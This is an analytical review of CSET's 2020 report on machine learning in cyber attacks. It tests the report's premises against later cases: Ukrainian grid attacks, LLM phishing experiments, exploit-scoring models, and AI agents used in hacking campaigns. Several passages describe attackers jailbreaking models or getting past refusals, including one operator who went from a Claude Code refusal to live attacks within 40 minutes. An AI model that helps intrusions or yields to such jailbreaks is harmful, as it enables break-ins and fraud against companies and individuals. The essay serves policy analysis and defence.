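# "Automating Cyber Attacks: Hype and Reality": the 2020 CSET report and the evidence since

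## The report, its argument and the terms it uses

*Automating Cyber Attacks*, by Ben Buchanan, John Bansemer and colleagues, is a report on whether machine learning, the technique behind most recent progress in artificial intelligence, will change how attackers break into computer networks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University that writes for policymakers, published it in November 2020. The five authors judged machine learning "overhyped yet important". They expected it to help soon with a few tasks, chiefly deceptive email, but saw little reason for most attackers to use it. They thought one branch of machine learning, reinforcement learning, might change much more later.

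Buchanan, the first author, ran CSET's Cybersecurity and AI Project, which CSET (2019) had launched a year earlier with a $2 million grant from the Hewlett Foundation. Bansemer was a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had held senior intelligence posts, according to CSET's *John Bansemer*. The other three, Dakota Cary, Jack Lucas and Micah Musser, were researchers at the centre. The report's question came from a list that Buchanan had drawn up for policymakers in May 2020 in *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. He asked how far machine learning would "reshape or supercharge" the steps of an attack. In a passage that CSET (2020) quoted, he already suspected that ordinary automation worked well enough alongside human hackers. Buchanan later worked in the White House from 2021 to 2025, part of that time as special advisor on AI, according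 to Berkman Klein Center's *Ben Buchanan*.

Buchanan and colleagues reviewed well-documented attacks and published research on machine learning. They went through an attack one step at a time and asked what learning systems could add to the tools attackers already had. They ran no experiments and gave no probabilities or dates, only phrases such as "near term" and "medium-to-long term". The closest they came to a dated forecast was a remark that it would be imprudent to rule out a usable reinforcement learning system for attackers "within the next few years". Readers therefore can't score the report as they would a forecasting tournament, but they can check its reasoning against later events by looking at whether the obstacles it described were real and whether they lasted.

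### The kill chain

"Automating Cyber Attacks" begins with two attacks from the 1980s, one manual and one automated. A hacker in Hanover, whose activity came to light in 1986, spent months working by hand through the computers of American universities, defence contractors and the Pentagon. He tried known account names with common passwords such as "guest", which worked more than 5 percent of the time. The other attack was the Morris Worm, a program that spread between computers without human direction and disabled more than 2,000 of them in 15 hours. Its author had no way to call it back, and it apparently did far more damage than he intended. Most later attacks fall between these two in how much they automate.

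To work out where machine learning might push attacks further towards the automatic end, the authors needed a list of the things an attacker does. They used the cyber kill chain, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2010), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, had adapted from military targeting doctrine at the defence company Lockheed Martin. The CSET version has six steps:

1. Reconnaissance: the attacker picks a target and gathers information about its people and machines.
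2. Weaponization: the attacker finds a vulnerability, meaning a software flaw that lets an outsider break the software's security, and combines malicious code with an exploit, the code that makes use of the flaw.
3. Delivery: the attacker gets the result onto the target's system, perhaps through an infected website, perhaps through spearphishing (deceptive messages tailored to a particular person or organisation).
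4. Command and control: the attacker opens a line of communication to the malicious code and steers it from afar.
5. Pivoting: the attacker moves from the first compromised machine to others and gains further access.
6. Actions on objective: the attacker does what all this was for, most often copying out data, sometimes extortion or sabotage.

Hutchins and colleagues had seven steps. They counted exploitation and installation separately, and treated movement through the network as something an attacker might do at the end. Writing for defenders, they argued that an attacker has to get through every step, so blocking any one of them stops the attack. Similarly, a tool that automates one of the report's six steps leaves the attacker to manage the other five in some other way. In 2010 a person usually did them by hand. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the malware of well-resourced groups "requires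 manual interaction" once it is inside.

Buchanan and colleagues concede that the kill chain model makes attacks look too linear. Attackers skip steps, merge them or return to earlier ones. For example, someone who has taken over one employee's email account can use it to send spearphishing messages to a more senior employee, which puts delivery in the middle of pivoting. Policy writers still use the model. The think tank CNAS (2025) warned that automating the full kill chain could speed attacks up from human to machine pace.

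### Rules and learning

Attackers automated parts of the chain long before machine learning was useful to them. Scanners have probed networks for weak points since the 1990s. The Conficker worm of 2008 generated 250 possible new addresses a day for its command channel, faster than defenders could easily block them. Both are examples of rule-based automation, in which software carries out steps its programmers wrote in advance. Machine learning software improves at a measurable objective by learning from data or from trial and error. It is not necessarily more powerful than rule-based automation, and the authors use a password-guessing program to explain why.

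A programmer might write rules for guessing passwords, such as combining dictionary words or replacing "S" with "$", but someone has to think of every rule. A learning program finds the most frequent combinations of characters in a large set of commonly used passwords and bases its guesses on them. Its guesses change when it receives newly stolen passwords, so it can adapt if a company steers customers away from passwords that have become too common, while the fixed rules become outdated. But if the attacker wants only a few accounts and can make only a few guesses, the learning program has too little to learn from, and the fixed rules work better.

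Such a program needs data and a single measurable objective, here the number of accounts cracked, perhaps weighted by how much each account matters. Real intrusions rarely have such a clear objective. An attacker who copies files faster is easier to notice, and it is hard to say in advance how much extra risk one more file is worth. Buchanan and colleagues saw such trade-offs as a reason to expect less of machine learning in attacks than its successes elsewhere suggested. Their reasoning applies most strongly to attackers who must train a system for the specific task, and much less to those who can use a capable system that somebody else has trained.

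"Automating Cyber Attacks" sorts machine learning into four kinds and warns that the labels are loose and overlap. Supervised learning works from labelled examples. After processing thousands of emails marked as spam or not spam, a system learns which patterns go with which label. The report predicted that supervised learning would help attackers decide which vulnerabilities to exploit, in the weaponization and delivery steps. Its evidence came from a tool for defenders, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates which known flaws attackers are likely to use. Compared with an older severity scale, the system cut the number of flaws that defenders had to fix by 76 percent for the same level of security. An attacker could use the same scores to look for potent flaws that defenders will leave for later.

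"Automating Cyber Attacks" uses "adversarial learning" for any system that learns by trial and error to beat another system, a much broader meaning than specialists give the term. The authors expected it to improve weaponization, through better fuzzers (tools that feed a program many inputs to find those that make it fail), and to help attackers evade antivirus software and other defences at every step. One fuzzer they cite uses a genetic algorithm, which mutates inputs at random and keeps the promising ones, and they acknowledge that most people would not call that machine learning.

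Generative learning produces new text, sound or images that fit a pattern. "Automating Cyber Attacks" links it mainly to delivery, where a convincing message may be all an attacker needs, and cites OpenAI's text generator GPT-3. Generative learning could also help disguise command-and-control traffic, according to the report.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward in its environment. Researchers trained an agent to play the video game Pong, for example, by using the score as the reward, without telling it how to play. "Automating Cyber Attacks" presents the technique as suited chiefly to pivoting, because an intruder in an unfamiliar network has to make a series of moves with incomplete information. It suggests that uses in reconnaissance, delivery and the sabotage of industrial equipment might follow. The report's optimism about the technique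 rests largely on results in games, above all those of DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaStar.

This classification fits current systems awkwardly. Language model agents, which plan, use software tools and act over many steps, are trained first to predict large amounts of text and then by reinforcement learning, so they belong in two of the categories at once. "Automating Cyber Attacks" does note that some of the most impressive advances came from combining techniques.

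### Two blackouts in Ukraine

The most striking example of automation without machine learning that Buchanan and colleagues give is a pair of attacks on Ukraine's power grid, a year apart. In the first, on 23 December 2015, attackers cut off about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, draws on interviews with the companies' staff and describes several people operating the circuit breakers from outside through remote-access software. They hit the three companies within half an hour of each other. In 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russian state hackers. Malicious software helped the attackers get in and slowed the recovery, but the industrial security company Dragos, in *CRASHOVERRIDE* (2017), attributed the outage itself to the attackers' direct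 handling of the controls. Buchanan and colleagues write that each substation took its own human operator, and that video of the attack suggests the intruders were still finding their way around the system during the attack.

On 17 December 2016, attackers with ties to the same group struck a substation in Kyiv with a program called CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer. Its makers had built their knowledge of grid equipment into the code, so it could find the breaker controls and switch them by itself. Dragos judged that attackers could reuse it immediately in Europe and in parts of the Middle East and Asia. Buchanan and colleagues saw this as perhaps "the most powerful sign yet" of the part automation would play in future attacks.

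The attack's automation was still rule-based and covered only the last step, which ran more or less on its own. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, examined the logs and found that the intruders had been in the victim's office network since October at the latest. They had moved from there to the grid controls using stolen passwords, simple scripts and other techniques familiar to any junior penetration tester, someone companies pay to try to break into their systems.

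The 2016 attack was more automated than the 2015 one but did less harm. The 2016 blackout lasted about 75 minutes, according to WeLiveSecurity (2017), the news site of the security firm ESET, and cut power equal to a fifth of Kyiv's consumption, according to *Industroyer*, an entry by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre. In 2015, some customers waited up to six hours for power to return. Buchanan and colleagues leave this comparison out. It doesn't refute their point, because many researchers thought the 2016 attack was a test, and Dragos later argued that the attackers had wanted something bigger, since they also tried and failed to disable protective equipment. But it is a reason not to treat an attack's degree of automation as a measure of its harm.

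### Five premises and an escape clause

The argument that the authors build on this material has five premises.

1. Existing automation meets the needs of most attackers. The authors assume that attackers, states especially, are generally rational and will switch only to something simpler, cheaper or more effective. NotPetya, the Russian worm of 2017, did billions of dollars of damage without any machine learning.
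2. Machine learning has limits that count against it in attacks. It needs plentiful data, adversaries can fool it, and few people have the expertise to apply it to hacking.
3. A few tasks gain anyway. Spearphishing gains soon, in both scale and success rate. Evading defences and discovering vulnerabilities probably gain too, though the authors describe the second as "a matter of continued debate".
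4. Reinforcement learning may change much more in the medium to long term. The authors call its impact speculative and say that they cannot predict when it will come.
5. The tools are dual-use, meaning useful to attackers and defenders alike, and the benefits go to whoever has the resources and skill to use them. Great powers therefore have the most to gain, and the United States should start early.

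The first two premises account for the word "overhyped", the third and fourth for "important". The fifth turns the assessment into advice.

The first premise is conditional. Buchanan and colleagues write that most attackers have no obvious need for machine learning, but add that if existing methods become less effective or "machine learning techniques become more accessible, this may change". This makes the premise hard to disprove, because if attackers took up machine learning in large numbers, that might only show that the condition had been met. Later in the report, they call it likely that hacking tools built on machine learning will "someday" be within reach of novices, as earlier hacking kits were. Scarce expertise would then be much less of an obstacle, which would remove part of the second premise and shrink the great powers' head start described in the fifth. Much of the argument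 therefore depends on how soon somebody would make machine learning easy for attackers to use, and Buchanan and colleagues gave no estimate of that.

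## Why the report expected most attackers to do without machine learning

The main example behind the first premise, that existing automation meets most attackers' needs, is the NotPetya worm.

### NotPetya and the case for old tools

In 2017 Russian attackers hijacked the automatic updates of a tax program used throughout Ukraine and sent out a worm. The worm then spread by itself, using a common password-stealing tool and a powerful but already known vulnerability. It encrypted the part of the disk that a computer needs to start. Victims saw a ransom note, but the worm's makers had included no way to reverse the encryption. The worm did its damage before most IT departments knew they were under attack. Buchanan and colleagues argue that a state that wants this kind of destruction would hardly bother to develop a machine learning system to spread it.

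The argument is convincing as far as spreading is concerned. Worms have, if anything, tended to spread too well. The makers of Conficker set millions of infected machines to contact a single criminal website on 1 December 2008, and the rush of traffic knocked the site offline.

NotPetya is weaker evidence about the rest of the kill chain. It spread easily because somebody had already done the hard parts: finding a powerful flaw and getting into the update system of a widely used program. An attacker looking for help would want it with those parts. The premise is also about "most attackers", and a worm built by a major state's hackers is little evidence about a small criminal group.

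Better support for the premise came later. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, reports that 82 percent of the intrusions detected in 2025 used no malware at all. The security firm Palo Alto Networks found that identity weaknesses, such as stolen passwords, played a material part in almost 90 percent of its investigations. Someone with a valid password has little need of an exploit, whoever or whatever wrote it. (Neither figure reveals how often AI helped to get the password.)

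### Three obstacles and a head start for strong states

The second premise lists three things that stand in the way of an attacker who does want machine learning.

One reason is that attackers lack training data. They have to gather most of the examples a learning system needs through reconnaissance. Buchanan and colleagues thought that a large spearphishing campaign would need emails showing how people in the target organisation write to each other. A program that hides its command traffic would have to learn what normal traffic looks like on the victim's network. Attackers mostly have to break in to get either kind of data, and by then they have much less use for it. Defenders can learn from their own traffic and activity logs.

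Another reason is that people can fool machine learning systems by tampering with the training data or making small changes to the inputs. Intruders could do this to an intrusion detection system, and defenders could do it to an attacker's system. The report gives no example of a defender succeeding at this, which is unsurprising, since hardly any attacker was known to have a learning system.

The last reason is a shortage of expertise. Fewer people understood machine learning than could hack, and fewer still could do both. Technology companies and governments were competing for the same few researchers. The authors expected money to draw those researchers towards general applications, leaving less effort for narrow offensive ones.

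The report concluded from these obstacles that machine learning would favour "already powerful states and organizations" more than it would favour attackers or defenders in general. Few large public datasets existed for training systems to attack networks. A state could build its own, though this would be slow and expensive, and could pay for the experts. Once the tools became easy to use, others could use them against poorly defended networks, such as those of city governments, and the leading states would have to keep developing better tools.

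All of this depends on an assumption that the authors never state: whoever wants a learning system for hacking has to build it.

### Models that somebody else trained

Attackers no longer need to build their own models, because they can use general-purpose language models. A company trains a model once and sells access to it. During the attack, the attacker gives the model facts about the target as ordinary text, such as a staff page, a list of machines or an error message.

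The data obstacle in the report combined two needs, examples to learn from and facts about the target. The model's developer now supplies the examples. The attacker still has to find the facts, but a handful may be enough where a training set would have needed thousands. Buchanan and colleagues already had evidence of this, because they write that GPT-3 could imitate an author's style after seeing only a few examples. Yet a few pages later they write that machine-aided spearphishing would seem to need a store of the target's emails. The two statements are compatible, since imitating someone's style is easier than knowing whom they write to and about what, but the first should have made them less confident of the second.

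One of the report's cases shows what else a general model might replace. Chinese hackers who had broken into networks holding the plans of the C-17, an American military cargo aircraft, could not copy everything without arousing suspicion and did not know which files mattered. They sent lists of thousands of file names to Su Bin, an aviation expert living in Canada, who marked the ones worth stealing. No attacker in 2020 could have trained a system for that job, because no training data existed. A current language model contains a good deal of information about aircraft and could at least make a first selection. In the espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the agent itself made decisions about which data to collect.

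The report predicted that commercial work on general applications would draw talent away from hacking. That prediction was wrong because the general work itself produced the hacking ability. Jessica Ji, a CSET researcher who was not one of the report's authors, told Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, that companies had improved their models' coding, and that this brought a "dramatic increase" in what the models could do in cybersecurity.

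A case from October 2026 indicates what an attack using AI agents can cost. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, found about two dozen installations of Cairn, an open-source platform for running AI agents, that hackers were using and had left exposed, so he could watch them work. According to a Reuters story, reprinted as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), the busiest hacker spoke Chinese and gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters. From 25 September the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. They appear to have run on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fagerland estimated the total cost at roughly $5,000, or about $50 for each successful break-in.

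At $50 a break-in, machine learning is plainly accessible and worthwhile for some attackers, which is an exception the report allowed to its first premise. The second premise holds up less well, because two of its three obstacles, training data and scarce experts, stopped mattering to anyone who could rent a model. The easy tools the report described were specialised hacking tools, not a general product that could hack because it could program.

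### Reliability

Unreliability, the remaining obstacle, has changed more than it has diminished. Some of it is plain error, which less skilled operators often can't recognise. According to CSIS, the ransomware programs FunkLocker and RALord share encryption flaws that come from templates generated by WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals.

The Cairn hacker's agents failed at about eleven of every twelve sites. This hardly matters to an attacker who will settle for any vulnerable online shop, because a failure does them little harm and the agents can move on to the next site. It matters much more to an attacker who wants to get into one particular ministry and stay unnoticed there. The report's concern about reliability therefore still applies to espionage and sabotage, but much less to indiscriminate crime.

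Attackers who rent a model also depend on its owner, who can refuse their requests, monitor them or cut them off. The report did not consider this weakness. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) found that members of criminal forums complain that jailbreaks, the tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety rules, are hard to find and often stop working within a week. Attackers can avoid this dependence by running an openly downloadable model themselves. Ji says that some open models have similar capability and cost less but may be harder to set up, whereas the forum users described the models they could run offline as slower and much worse. A determined attacker can also get past refusals. According to CSIS, the operator who breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 went from a refusal by Claude Code to live attacks in 40 minutes.

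A language model agent acts on the text it reads, and the defender controls some of that text. In principle, defenders could deceive the agent by planting misleading text for it to find, much as the report suggested. But such deception did not decide the outcome in any of the cases here.

### Who uses AI, and for what

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

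Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 account holders, 560 (67 percent) used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5 percent) used it for lateral movement, the part of pivoting in which an intruder goes from one machine to the next. Activity shifted somewhat towards work inside networks between the first six months of the year and the second, as searching for accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9 percent and phishing fell by 8.6 percent.

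Between the two halves of the study, the share of account holders rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 percent. Guru and colleagues calculate the rating by adding three components: the threat the person seems to pose, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. They add the components rather than multiply them so that a zero in one does not cancel the others. Someone who writes working malware but has no known victim can therefore still score highly, and so can a beginner who produces a dangerous exploit without meaning any harm. This is sensible for a company deciding which accounts to look at first, but it also means that the increase doesn't measure successful attacks, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. They add that better detection may explain part of the rise.

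The study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, so the 832 accounts are not a representative sample even of those Anthropic banned. Everyone in the sample used Claude, so the study cannot measure what share of attackers use AI.

An account holder's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. The least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's summary, which Davison (2026) reprinted in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*. We would expect this if beginners were getting the skills they lack from Claude, but it could also be because skilled attackers don't ask Claude for things they can do themselves.

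Research on criminal forums has found much more modest benefits from AI. Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 AI-related threads, from the three years after ChatGPT's release, out of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts. They sorted the threads by topic with software, read about 3,200 closely, and later extended the data to July 2026. Beginners got little out of AI coding tools and did better with ready-made scripts that had circulated for years. People who could already program saved some time, mostly on generic code. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a language model to discover a new vulnerability. When one forum member showed off a way of disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another replied that a security analyst could deal with it within an hour.

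Many forum members began using Claude from January 2026, but again mostly for ordinary programming. By the middle of the year, Hughes and colleagues had seen no evidence that AI had caused "major structural disruption" of the hacking side of cybercrime. This is close to what the 2020 report predicted, and for the same reason, which is that the old tools were good enough.

In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) searched about 373,000 posts and comments from fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, for 32 AI-related terms. The posts and comments ran from 2018 to January 2026, and 0.3 percent of them contained a match. The hacking community accounted for 62 percent of the matches, while the communities for exploiting banks and laundering money had eight matches in total. Mentions rose from 1.4 a month before ChatGPT's release to 29 a month after it. The researchers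 write that AI "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge. That is a strong word, because even in the hacking community only 1 percent of posts and comments matched. However, the list included product names and set phrases but not the word "AI" by itself, so the true share must be higher.

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, so they would miss closed groups and state hackers, who plan elsewhere. Someone with a method that works also has good reason to keep quiet about it. The researchers answer that a really useful method would sooner or later have produced guides and services for sale, as earlier ones did. That is a reasonable answer for methods that had been around for a year or two, but less so for agents that had only recently become good enough. Ji told Forlini that the tools had improved meaningfully over the past year or so, and the Cairn campaign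 began more than two months after the forum data ended. The forum studies are probably right about the period they cover but already somewhat out of date.

### Use and added harm

None of these counts measures how much harm AI has added, because that would require knowing what the same attackers would have done without it.

CSIS cites a figure from the security firm CrowdStrike that attacks by adversaries who use AI rose 89 percent from 2024 to 2025. If a gang starts drafting its emails with a chatbot, the figure may include all its attacks, even those it would have carried out anyway. CSIS warns that most of the attacks counted relied on existing methods. It concludes that AI has made attackers faster and cheaper without giving them new kinds of attack, though its evidence comes largely from companies that sell security or AI. The FBI's figures have a similar problem. In 2025 it received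 more than 22,000 complaints of fraud involving AI, with losses of over $893 million, according to Sundriyal and colleagues. That equals about 5 percent of all cybercrime losses reported for 2024, but some of the victims would surely have lost their money to fraud without AI.

The Cairn campaign is better evidence because it is easier to compare with human work. A successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. A hundred break-ins would therefore take about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work, without counting the failures. The hacker got through that much work in about three weeks. A skilled person might have been faster per site, but it is hard to believe that one person would have broken into as many companies by hand.

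Reuters could not establish how much data the agents took. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the home appliance maker SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. Other attacks that autumn did clearer harm. According to Claims Journal, the Israeli firm Gambit Security documented a series of agent-driven break-ins at 25 companies in which the attackers stole at least 600,000 credit card records. Forlini reports that in another attack, on the coding platform OpenCode, intruders got into the accounts of 1.4 percent of its users and spent their money, as much as $1,700 in some cases. These losses are far smaller than the billions of dollars in damage that NotPetya caused.

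### Did great powers gain most?

The early cases only partly fit the report's claim about strong states. A Chinese state-sponsored group was probably behind the espionage campaign of November 2025, one of the first confirmed attacks in which an agent did most of the work. Less than a year later, a lone hacker was running agents against a thousand websites for $5,000. The public cases suggest that states had only a short head start, but their real lead may have been longer, since states do not publish their successes.

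CSIS argues that AI has mostly just refined what Russia and China could already do. Fancy Bear, a Russian state group, built a language model into malware called LAMEHUG, but CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness. CrowdStrike expects the largest benefits to go to mid-level groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira or North Korea's hackers, who know enough to check a model's work but used to lack the people to operate at scale. North Korean operatives, for example, use AI to invent job applicants, mask their faces in video interviews and do the programming for three or four remote jobs at once.

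Well-resourced actors do have a head start, but AI companies control much of it. They have the data, computing power and scarce experts that the report expected states to gather for themselves, and they can decide who gets their strongest models. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release and instead gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software.

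## Near-term gains in phishing, finding software flaws and evading defences

The third premise covers the tasks where Buchanan and colleagues did expect machine learning to help attackers, especially spearphishing, but also finding vulnerabilities and evading defences. Since 2020, the biggest measured advance has been in exploiting software. Phishing has increased more in volume than in persuasiveness, and the evidence of progress is weakest for evasion.

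### The Twitter experiments

The report's main evidence on phishing was SNAP_R, a program built by two researchers at the security company ZeroFOX and described in *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016). It sorted Twitter users by their profiles and picked those who seemed likely to click or worth deceiving. It then found the words a target used most often, had a small neural network write a tweet around them, and posted the tweet with a shortened link at an hour when the target was usually active. Twitter suited the program because people there were used to broken English and short links.

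Buchanan and colleagues write that SNAP_R had a success rate of 66 percent in its first test and 20 percent in a later one. Seymour and Tully, who tested the program on 90 users, gave 66 percent as the top of a range that began at 30 percent, because some clicks might have come from bots that check links automatically. *Generative Models for Spear Phishing Posts on Social Media* (Seymour and Tully, 2018) explains that the 30 percent figure counts only clicks that came through Twitter itself.

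They also ran a two-hour race between the program and a person. The person sent 129 tweets and got at most 49 clicks, while the program sent 819 and got at most 275. The program's click rate was slightly lower (34 percent against 38), so it got more clicks only because it sent about six times as many tweets.

The 20 percent figure comes from *A Simulated Cyberattack on Twitter* (Bossetta, 2018). Bossetta adapted SNAP_R shortly before that year's American midterm elections and used a fake news account to send links to 138 politically active users, 27 of whom clicked before Twitter restricted the account. His text generator was simpler, recombining words from the target's own tweets, and he had no control group. The machine-written text may have contributed little to the clicks, since every tweet carried the same "breaking news" banner.

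Buchanan and colleagues also cited one real crime, in which a fraudster in 2019 used the cloned voice of a chief executive to trick a British energy company into transferring $243,000. Altogether, they offered little evidence for their most confident prediction.

### Phishing with language models

Buchanan and colleagues thought attackers would see a major gain even if text generation removed only 80 percent of the work of crafting a spearphishing email. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured the saving in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Working by hand on four targets, they needed about 34 minutes for each. With a tool that ran mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a person checking the results, they needed less than three minutes, a saving of 92 percent. Most of the gain came from the tool's ability to search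 the web, because by hand they had spent more than 23 of the 34 minutes researching the target. A program that could only write, which is what Buchanan and colleagues had considered, would have saved at most 30 percent of the time.

Heiding and colleagues then sent emails to 101 people, recruited mostly around universities and divided at random into four groups. The click rate was 12 percent for ordinary phishing, 54 percent for both an email written by human experts and fully automated emails, and 56 percent for automated emails that a person had checked. They concluded that AI performed on par with human experts. However, the experts wrote a single email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a different one for each recipient. Each group also had only about 25 people, so one more click would raise its rate by about four percentage points. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language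 Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so it is also evidence about the models of 2024.

A much larger experiment was less favourable to the models. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They searched the web for each person's email address. Small language models running on the researchers' own hardware then turned the results into a profile, chose a fictitious sender and wrote the email.

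| Type of email | Emails sent | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a researcher | 100 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by language models | 3,310 | 10.0% |
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a language model | 2,165 | 3.7% |

In the study by Czybik and colleagues, personalisation raised the click rate by a factor of between 1.5 and 2 on a like-for-like comparison, although they write that it "almost triples" the rate. The like-for-like gain is smaller because they could personalise emails only for people with some public information online, and those people also clicked on generic emails more often than others did, at average rates of about 7 percent for the machine-written email and 5 percent for the human-written one.

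Personalisation hardly helped for the third of recipients with the longest profiles, with 6.3 percent clicking, against 5.6 and 5.3 percent for the generic emails. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the details that made a message convincing. Buchanan and colleagues had worried that attackers would lack data about their targets, but in this test emails based on a few facts worked better than those based on many.

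The researcher who wrote the 100 emails by hand had five minutes to read about each person and two minutes to write, and got more than twice the models' click rate. The models were weak, chosen because a cautious attacker might not want an AI company to see what they were doing. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles, so a current commercial model would probably narrow the gap. As in the Twitter race, the machine's advantage was volume. Even these weak models got 330 clicks for about $120, or three cents an email, while the researcher got 24 clicks for nearly 12 hours' work.

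Both rates might have been higher if the university had not trained its staff to expect phishing. Other groups may be easier or harder to deceive. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), researchers sent 108 older volunteers one to three AI-written emails each, and 11 percent of the volunteers fell for them. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) found that people rated AI-written emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails, but it did not count clicks.

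The report correctly predicted that automation would increase the scale of spearphishing. It also predicted a higher success rate. Automated spearphishing does succeed more often than mass mailings, but in the best large comparison, a skilled person still did much better.

### Choosing which flaws to exploit

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), the report's example of supervised learning, covers only known vulnerabilities. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, built it from 25,159 vulnerabilities published over two years. Attackers exploited 921 of them (3.7 percent) within a year of publication, so a company that tried to fix them all would waste most of its effort.

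The original EPSS is a logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. It has 16 variables, including the software's maker and whether anyone has published exploit code. Each variable adds to or subtracts from a score *s*, which starts at −6.18, and the probability of exploitation is 1/(1 + e^−*s*). Leaving aside a variable that counts references to the flaw, a flaw in a Microsoft product that lets an attacker run code remotely has a score of −6.18 + 2.44 + 0.57 + 0.23 = −2.94, which gives a probability of 5 percent. If somebody publishes exploit code and it goes into a ready-made hacking toolkit, the score rises by 3.50 and the probability rises to 64 percent.

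The 76 percent cut in work that Buchanan and colleagues credit to EPSS came from an earlier model by some of the EPSS researchers. The system itself cut work by 78 to 86 percent, depending on the severity threshold it was compared with.

EPSS is now an established tool. According to *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026), its scores change daily as new information comes in, and defenders often combine them with severity ratings. Buchanan and colleagues warned that attackers could use the scores to pick flaws, but gave no example of this. A more serious problem may be the weight the scores give to published exploit code. The absence of such code is less reassuring if a model can write an exploit on demand than it was when writing one took a skilled person a long time.

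### From fuzzers to models that write exploits

The report described fuzzers as a way to find unknown flaws. Those that use machine learning work out over many rounds what sort of input a program expects and find subtle ways to break it. But a crash only hints at a vulnerability, so someone then had to work out why the program had crashed and whether an attacker could use the flaw, and write the exploit. Buchanan and colleagues wrote that people would "always" play a significant part in such work.

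Language models can do both parts of the job, but not necessarily equally well. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review by a research group that tracks AI progress, examined each part separately for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release.

Exploit development is easier to measure than flaw discovery. Testers give the model a known flaw, and a computer checks whether the exploit works. For discovery, nobody knows how many flaws a large program contains, so testers can't tell what share a model has found. The number found also depends on where people look and how much they spend, as well as on the tool. A higher score on a single measure of "hacking ability" could therefore reflect a larger budget rather than a better model.

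For exploit development, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The sceptics who had seen no difference between the two models were relying partly on tests of an earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly on benchmarks where both models scored close to the maximum. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview could often run arbitrary code on the target, which earlier models could rarely do.

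The evidence on discovery comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected defenders. Epoch AI found that serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations were 142 percent above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and with that much searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws.

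Reports from users are mixed. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new classes of vulnerability. In curl, a very widely audited data-transfer tool, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier tools. But earlier AI scanners had already checked the code, which weakens this evidence against the model because there may have been little left to find.

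Epoch AI concluded that the model's practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and was probably mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. That gain comes partly from the model's skill at writing exploits, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real. This could save defenders a lot of work, even if the model finds no more flaws than its predecessors.

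Tests of a later model provide better evidence on the word "always". Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests that the security company ran with OpenAI. In one set of 226 challenges, the model had to break into current, real software and devices in which nobody had planted a flaw or prepared a route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days. One was in a widely used database system, where the model used the flaw to run its own code on the server. Another was in the part of a common browser that runs website code, but the testers had switched off the browser's sandbox, a protective layer that a real attacker would also have to get through.

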